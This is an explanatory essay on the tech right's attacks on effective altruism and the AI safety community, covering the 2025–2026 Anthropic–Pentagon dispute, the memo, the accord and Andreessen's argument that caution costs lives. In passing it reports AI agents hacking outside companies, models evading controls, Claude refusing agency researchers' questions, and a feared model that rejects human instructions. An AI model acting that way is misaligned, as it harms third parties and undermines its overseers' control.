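# The tech right's hostility to effective altruism and the AI safety community

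## The groups in the dispute

In mid-September 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on the social network X. In the rest of the post, the department promised that the United States would remain dominant in artificial intelligence (AI). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Its best-known recommendation is to pay for mosquito nets in countries with malaria.

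The post fit a wider pattern. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. In the same week, President Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world "a hoax", as quoted in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

AI safety connects effective altruism (EA), which also funds mosquito nets, to the Pentagon. Many effective altruists came to think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and EA donors paid for research and advocacy to prevent one. Some of those advocates want governments to slow AI development or to test new systems before release. The administration wants to speed development up, mainly, it argues, to keep the country from falling behind China. Its officials could also draw on arguments that some investors and founders on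 the American right had been making against EA since 2023.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruists trace their ideas to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer argued that this follows from a general principle: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle makes no exception for distance, so a person who can save a life abroad for a modest sum has the same duty as the passer-by. Many philosophers agree about the pond but resist the principle because it has no obvious stopping point, since after each donation there is always another child to save. Singer still defends it, and he restated the case in October 2026 in *The critics of the effective altruism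 movement don’t understand it*, his newsletter's reply to the Defense Department, with bed nets as the present-day example.

People who accept a duty to give must still decide where to give and how much. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses charities. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, evaluators had until then looked at things like overhead costs and executive pay, whereas GiveWell looked at how much good a charity did. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income, a fixed if somewhat arbitrary answer to how much to give. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when people around the Oxford group wanted a label for the whole enterprise.

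Singer's reply credits the movement with directing $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell expects to save more than 340,000 lives. Singer is a party to the dispute, and the number of lives is GiveWell's own forecast rather than a count. The programme would be large even if that forecast were heavily discounted, and few of the movement's critics on the right have attacked it.

The movement now focuses mostly on three causes: global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals, and global catastrophic risk, which covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The Standard's explainer, quoting the philosopher and EA proponent Richard Chappell, calls the last cause the most controversial.

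The makeup of EA's membership has become part of the dispute. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called EA "in some ways a textbook political target" for Trump. It cited a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, 68.8% were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4. The figures match *EA Survey 2024*, which Rethink Priorities ran, although Forlini credits the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. In the full results, only 4.5% of respondents placed themselves on the right, compared with 7.3% who chose "libertarian" and 11.9% in the centre. Within the left-leaning majority, opinion had moved since 2022 from the left towards the centre-left.

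These figures come from the 2,078 people who chose to answer. There is no membership roll to compare them with, and the researchers who ran the survey suspect that less committed effective altruists were less likely to take part. Participation had also fallen, from 3,245 people answering the question about gender in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The survey therefore probably describes the committed core better than the wider circle of people who give to a recommended charity once a year. Still, only a very strange pattern of non-response could hide a large conservative wing.

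### Longtermists, rationalists and the AI safety community

The terms "effective altruist", "rationalist", "longtermist" and "doomer" refer to different groups that share many members, but critics often use the terms interchangeably.

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so an action that slightly improves their chances could matter more than a large benefit now. They give special weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never fall, even if it killed no one. People who aren't longtermists can also fear existential risk, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. In the dispute, objections to longtermist arithmetic don't answer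 that concern.

The rationalists are a community that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. They originally focused on how to think well, including how to weigh evidence, put probabilities on beliefs and notice one's own biases. Yudkowsky has also warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. The Standard's explainer attributes much of EA's interest in AI to the rationalists and notes that the two movements share many members and ideas.

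The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One large branch of the research is alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it. Other members test models for dangerous abilities or draft laws.

A few careers show that the groups only partly overlap. Hassenfeld is as central to EA as anyone, but he has spent his career at GiveWell working on charities for the world's poorest people, not on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-standing LessWrong writer with a widely read newsletter on AI, fears AI a great deal but says he is not an effective altruist. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He came to that view through his own science, not through EA or LessWrong. Karnofsky's career,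 by contrast, spans almost all of the overlap between the groups. After GiveWell he led Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, as it became a major funder of AI safety work, and he later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, though Scribner notes that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

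"Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think AI may well cause catastrophe. It fits some members of each of these groups and many people outside them. Singer, whose essay inspired EA, rejects the label for himself. He thinks AI can go well, and he supports the people working on its risks.

### The critics

The tech right is a set of investors, founders and officials who combine support for fast technological development with right-wing politics. Most of them hold some form of accelerationism, the view that technology should develop faster and that attempts to slow it do harm. Its most explicit form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name parodies effective altruism. The tech right is much smaller than the American right, and people can believe in rapid progress without sharing the tech right's politics.

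David Sacks, an entrepreneur and investor, is the tech right's most prominent voice on AI policy. He is a partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures and a host of the *All-In* podcast. Trump named him White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. News outlets describe his position differently. In September 2026, CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and Scribner called him a "Trump adviser and former AI czar" the same week.

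Scribner's wording is more exact. On 25 March 2026 the White House named Sacks co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). A day later Sacks said on television that his time as a special government employee was over. US rules limit such employees to 130 days of work in twelve months. Reuters reported this as his departure from the czar's job (*White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, The Straits Times), but a senior White House adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would keep his czar duties (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). The confusion may come from the executive order that set up the council. According to Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President’s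 Council on Science and Technology*, the order makes the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto" one of the two co-chairs, so the seat seems to come with a version of the old title.

It is safest to say that Sacks co-chairs PCAST and no longer serves as the full czar. The council can only make recommendations, but it has been given a subject close to the dispute. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported a White House statement that Trump had asked the council for a report on AI risks. Sacks has said for more than a year that others exaggerate those risks.

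Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, sits on the same council. R&D World counted seven chief executives or co-founders of technology companies, two technology investors (including Andreessen) and one academic among the council's 13 members. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and has the most direct authority over military technology of the people named here.

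The other three critics are best known for their companies. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, is a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund and chairman of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and armies. Sacks and Kratsios are former associates of his. Thiel's objections to the AI safety community draw as much on religion and political theory as on economics. Shyam Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, runs the chip company Extropic and helped start e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos.

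### Five separate charges

The critics accuse effective altruists and their allies of five things, often in the same interview. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and some are hard to reconcile with others.

In 2023 Andreessen used the word "cult" for people who worry about AI risk. The word means little more than "people with strange and intense beliefs" when used as an insult, but as a checkable claim it means a high-control group, one that governs what its members believe, whom they see and whether they can leave. An apocalyptic belief doesn't by itself make a group high-control, since a group can hold one and still let its members leave.

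The charge that effective altruists are seeking power concerns everyone else. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a commentary from a partisan newsletter in early 2026, argued that effective altruists think they can calculate the right moral answer and that this entitles them to override constitutional government. It was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has similarly accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as quoted by Forlini. A company that sets conditions on a sale is not obviously seizing power, so the charge has to rest on something broader, such as the movement's money, its people in government posts and its effect on decisions.

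Sacks mainly accuses funders and nonprofits, which he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", of manufacturing fear of AI. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). His position is narrower than that of Trump, whose word "hoax" leaves no room for legitimate worry. In May 2025 Sacks called mass job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that companies were hyping them without evidence. The quotation comes from a partisan blog post that admires him, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A donor can pay for a true warning, so proof of funding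 would not settle whether the alarm is out of proportion to the danger.

The charge of a commercial scheme is aimed instead at the AI companies, above all Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by a regulated company to serve itself and burden its rivals. According to this charge, Anthropic frightens the public so that the government will impose expensive requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. This is hard to reconcile with the cult charge, because it implies that people warn about AI for their own benefit rather than out of belief. The two charges could apply to different people, or a sincere belief could also be profitable, but a critic who makes both should explain whom each one describes.

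Finally, some critics claim that the movement's ethics is itself dangerous. Michael has called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". The worry is that people who judge actions by the total good they expect to result can talk themselves into fraud or violence when the promised benefit is large enough. Critics point to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was EA's most famous donor before a jury convicted him of fraud. Critics often add a milder complaint about whom the movement chooses to help first. Singer mentions an internal White House memo that accused it of "putting shrimp over families", a jab at its concern for farmed animals. A person could agree with the memo without thinking effective altruists are more likely than anyone else to commit a crime.

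## How former allies became opponents, 2013 to 2026

### Early patrons

In 2013 Peter Thiel gave a keynote talk at the Effective Altruism Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, barely two years after the movement got its name. He had already been funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years. It had few other rich backers, and Thiel's gifts to it eventually passed $1 million. Through people around the institute he also met the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors.

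At the time, the people who wanted to build a superintelligence and the people who feared one were often the same, so backing both didn't seem odd. Yudkowsky had started his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and only gradually came to think that a carelessly built one would probably kill everyone. Thiel and the researchers agreed that AI might become the most important technology of the century and that universities were neglecting it. Hardly anyone in their circle was asking a government to act.

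Elon Musk became involved a little later and gave more. In 2014 he warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in January 2015 he pledged $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He spoke on a panel at an effective altruism conference that summer. In December he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, partly because he feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Thiel was among the backers. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. As late as August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's book on longtermism as "a close match for my philosophy".

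Critics on the left, such as Gyauch-Lewis (2026) in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argue that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth. That may describe some donors, but it fits Thiel poorly, because he was funding AI research before effective altruism existed and never became known for funding malaria bed nets.

### The split of 2022 and 2023

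Two events in November 2022 ended the easy coexistence. When FTX collapsed, effective altruists lost their richest donor and much of their reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and AI went from an academic topic to a commercial product that soon had its own lobby.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was too little. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Until then the two sides had mostly disagreed about forecasts. These proposals would have stopped one side from building more powerful systems, which gave venture investors a direct stake in the dispute.

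Effective accelerationism (e/acc) was about a year old when the pause letter gave it a serious opponent. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his online profile. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 listed "existential risk" among the ideas behind what he called a campaign against technology. A month later, OpenAI's board, which included people with EA ties, dismissed Altman, who returned after five days. Accelerationists took the dismissal as evidence of how EA would use power.

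Musk is hard to describe as an ally who became an opponent. He founded a rival company, xAI, in the same year that he signed the pause letter. In August 2024, after endorsing Trump, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that Andreessen's firm was fighting.

### The turn to Trump

The tech right's main grievance against the Biden administration over AI was an executive order of October 2023. The order required the makers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It also directed agencies to write standards for checking AI's cyber and biological risks, as the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny recounts in *AI je novou frontou kulturní války* ("AI is a new front in the culture war").

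Investors saw the order as a first step towards a licensed industry. Andreessen gave the fullest version of the complaint in a podcast interview after the 2024 election. He said Biden officials had told him in spring 2024 that the government would allow only a few large companies to build advanced AI, under its close control, and that there was no point in funding startups. If true, this would have threatened a venture firm's survival as a business. But the account comes from only one side of the conversation, and the published order didn't limit the number of companies.

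AI was only part of the complaint against the Biden administration. When Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July 2024, they also criticised the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and its proposal to tax unrealised capital gains. Sacks, whose interests also included crypto, had hosted a Trump fundraiser in San Francisco the month before. Thiel, who had backed Trump in 2016, did not donate in the 2024 race. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on returning to office, saying that American AI companies needed to innovate free of burdensome regulation.

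Several of the critics, including Sacks, had argued with effective altruists online and on podcasts in 2023. By early 2025 they had government jobs and were writing policy.

### The exchange of October 2025

Anthropic was the company most exposed to the change. It had repeatedly opposed an administration-backed proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, and was the only major AI lab to support California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Dario Amodei had also called for tighter limits on chip exports to China and once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports these details.

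In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He argued that advanced AI systems had come to resemble mysterious creatures more than predictable machines, and that some fear of them was reasonable. Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in the service of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. His reply addressed Anthropic's motives and lobbying rather than Clark's argument about the technology. Anthropic had in fact supported a state law.

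Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, extended the criticism from one company to a movement. According to Nolan's summary, he argued that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry at losing influence and credibility. He spoke of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of trying to make law for the whole country through California. His argument foreshadowed most of those made in 2026, including the claim that the warnings are revenge by people who lost an election.

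Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Amodei was more conciliatory, publishing a statement that agreed with Vice President JD Vance on the need to maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use and said the company had chosen to present itself as a foe of the administration.

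A less formal campaign started in the same month. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* describes an account on X called "Doomers are dumb". The account had appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI was incorporated. That group is tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC with backers from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm. In October, around the time Build American AI began to campaign in public, the account dropped its generic jokes and started posting relentlessly about AI. It sparred with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed sceptic whose account began posting about AI on the same day. Lorenz and Johnston conclude that the super PAC is linked to several such accounts. The matching dates suggest a link but don't show who paid. Johnston also runs a watchdog group that campaigns against OpenAI.

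### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the military used Claude in classified systems. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, cites an Al Jazeera report that this included the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

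The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use for Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic continued to prohibit the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for the weapons and that the surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation.

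In late February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday to drop the restrictions. When it refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over two clauses in a contract, but Hegseth attributed the refusal to effective altruism, a philosophy that Anthropic's leaders disclaim. His words about "sanctimonious rhetoric" came from this dispute. Dossier accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for standing on principle with the American military when it had just loosened its own safety framework to keep up with competitors and had accepted investment from Qatar.

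A supply-chain designation bars a company's products from military contracts, including those held by other contractors. The government had normally reserved it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The two courts reached opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation that rested on a military procurement statute. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

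On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, sets out the reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. If a model refused a request in the middle of a battle, people could die. The majority thought this was enough and that the act doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it does.

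The ruling rests partly on weak facts. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and on its theoretical ability to push updates. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals the court cited.

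The two courts can both be right about intent because they were reading different statutes, but they disagree outright about retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, and the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had not. Anyone who cites the affair as proof that the administration persecutes believers in AI safety, or that it merely enforces contracts, is relying on one court and ignoring the other.

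Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had interpreted a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any contractor. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, and called this "the hallmark of pretext", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The best-known signatories, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served Democratic presidents, although the full group had worked for both parties.

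In the latest reported step in the lawsuit, the government filed its opposition to a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

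### The campaign of September 2026

Over the summer the argument about regulation had moved to Washington. In July thousands of employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to get involved. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured an oversight body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. In August Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead (Freedom Bunker).

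AI agents then hacked outside companies in a series of incidents, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September. Amodei called for slower development. Altman and Musk agreed with him, which put Musk back on the same side as the people he had funded a decade earlier. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big labs.

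On Monday 14 September, AI-related shares fell around the world, and Trump began posting that the warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy". He blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He listed the fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and called himself the "Hoax Buster". In another post he said that the people who predict disaster from AI had earlier predicted it from climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries" for an evil cause and, without naming anyone, promised that the public would soon learn whom they were working for.

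That day Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the summit run by Sacks's podcast. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that the robots would not be taking over and that critics were playing into the hands of "political people" or of China. But he was a little less absolute than the word "hoax" suggests, since he also said that "we have to be careful" and ought to "do things prudently", as ITPro reported in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*.

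Trump's reasoning differed from that of his adviser Sacks, who thought the rules would make Anthropic richer. Trump thought they would ruin the companies that asked for them. In a post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*). Vance said only that he found it a "bit weird" for AI companies to be begging the government to regulate them (Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026)). All three could tell voters to distrust the warnings, but the rules could not both enrich and ruin the same company.

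The "Americanism" post appeared at the start of that week on an account belonging to Emil Michael's research and engineering office at the Pentagon, not on the department's main account. Another post from the office's account began "No dooming". On 16 September an account linked to the department published a picture of Trump, fist raised, superimposed on the Pentagon, with a caption saying that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*). Gold's report on the administration's "meme campaign" appeared the next day.

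Michael made the argument at more length on Fox News, where he said that the EA movement was pouring money into Washington. He said promoters of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" were part of a coordinated effort to frighten people into decisions that would benefit "some of these incumbents" (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026).

Media outlets friendly to the tech right attacked effective altruism on cultural grounds. The *New York Post* called effective altruists "woke elitists" and globalists who believe in open borders and genderless pronouns, and it listed climate change and strict AI regulation as the goals they cared about most. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders, but climate change has never been one of the movement's three main causes, and the list left out malaria. A second *Post* story, about Nate Soares, president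 of Yudkowsky's institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focused on his relationship with a sex writer and barely mentioned his work. Fox News and *The Free Press* also ran pieces on the dangers of the movement's views about AI.

The campaign showed little early sign of calming the public, if that was what officials hoped for. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll, taken after the campaign began, in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll can't show whether the campaign backfired or failed to offset a month of frightening news.

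### The memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained it and reported that a Trump political adviser, whom they did not name and who does not work for the White House, had written it for Trump to read. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) later called it "a White House memo", and Singer called it an internal one. Curi and Caputo's description is better because they had the document and were specific about its author. Officials passed the memo around, but it was not a statement of government policy.

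The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The list that includes its line about shrimp and families also accuses the movement of preferring foreigners to citizens, hypothetical future people to the living, and possible machine minds to Americans. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds", and Bankman-Fried.

Much of the document concerns Anthropic. It names Dario Amodei among the people who "built" the EA network, along with his sister Daniela, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy. It calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". The memo doesn't directly connect Dario Amodei or Bankman-Fried with abortion, veganism or digital rights, but it places these people and subjects side by side and leaves readers to infer a connection.

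Amodei has a family tie to effective altruism, and AFP describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days. But the history doesn't support calling him a founder, since GiveWell and the Oxford philosophers created the institutions. Anthropic has reasons to understate the connection. The Amodeis disclaim the label, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Those statements could both be true even if the company is full of people with EA backgrounds.

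Curi and Caputo also report that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil before the midterm elections because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

### The accord and the months after

On 29 September, five days after the story about the memo, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI safety, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but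 it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Safety advocates had long asked for outside audits, although most wanted the law to require them. After two weeks of calling the danger a hoax, the president had now endorsed precautions against it, in partnership with the company his allies were presenting as the face of doom.

Auditors' access still depended on what each AI company chose to allow. In November, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded after 11 weeks at Anthropic that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

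Effective altruists responded to the attacks by talking more. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded to AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith. He said people had become curious about the movement since the summer, and cited attendance at its October conference in New York as evidence of a recovery from the FTX years. His job involves promoting the movement, and he gave no figures to support the claim.

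The administration kept up its pressure on Anthropic after the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, having sold its shares at $83 each. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview and adds, citing CNBC, that the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The shares were falling on the morning of the interview. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, complained about the timing and said the administration needed to coordinate its messages better. A week later, in a column for *The Blaze*, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) revived the cult and regulatory charges and presented the listing as the payoff of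 a years-long campaign of fear.

By then, companies with no special link to effective altruism were also giving the warnings. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of self-improving systems (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

Sacks expressed a similar fear in a clip that circulated on 1 December. He said his biggest worry was a company that trains a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, with moral status and the freedom to reject human instructions. He was referring to Anthropic, and called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" (Freedom Bunker).

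## The accelerationist argument that caution costs lives

Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that if AI can save lives, people who slow it down are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. He blames myths such as Frankenstein for the public's fear of technology, a fear he considers deadly. He had made the same case four months earlier, in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his venture firm, a16z. The firm still promotes these ideas, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

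In the June essay, Andreessen also attacks the motives of people who warn about AI, calling some of them paid "bootleggers" and others members of a cult. But he says that impugning motives isn't enough, and his argument about lives doesn't depend on these attacks.

### Growth, medicine and false alarms

The argument begins with economic growth, which Andreessen credits with nearly everything good in modern life. He names three sources of growth: a larger population, more natural resources and better technology. Because birth rates are falling and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He thinks most of the benefit goes to the public, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create.

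Andreessen exaggerates when he claims that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Economic historians estimate that world income per head has risen roughly fifteenfold since 1820. But that rise still supports his argument, because it came with far longer lives and far fewer child deaths.

He expects AI to be the next and largest step because more intelligence helps with every other problem. His main example is medicine, where he thinks doctors working with AI could find cures that neither would find alone. He thinks AI could also prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

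"Murder" is a strange word for this, since a person who delays a technology doesn't intend anyone's death. Andreessen's view of patients who die because a cure was delayed resembles Singer's view of the drowning child, though Andreessen uses a harsher word for the failure to save them. Anyone who objects when effective altruists count statistical lives should object to this argument too.

When the manifesto appeared, *Fortune* (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The pause letter of that year did not cover specialised medical tools. Some later proposals go further. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms, which would surely slow some medical work. *Fortune* also asked about the lives that AI might end, a question that is harder for Andreessen to answer.

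Andreessen replies that AI won't decide to kill anyone. In the June essay he calls the fear a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code with no goals of its own, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also calls the fear unscientific, asking "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

The demand for a test is fair. Researchers can't run an experiment in which an AI takes over the world, but they can test for steps that would lead there, such as whether a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend or evades their controls. By that standard, the toaster comparison now looks weak. AI agents hacked outside companies in 2026, although they were not alive and their makers had not meant them to attack those companies. These incidents don't show that extinction is likely. But the claim that a superintelligence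 would be safe is just as hard to test in advance, so the lack of a decisive experiment doesn't favour either side.

Andreessen also says that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and that the panic over nuclear power did lasting damage. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

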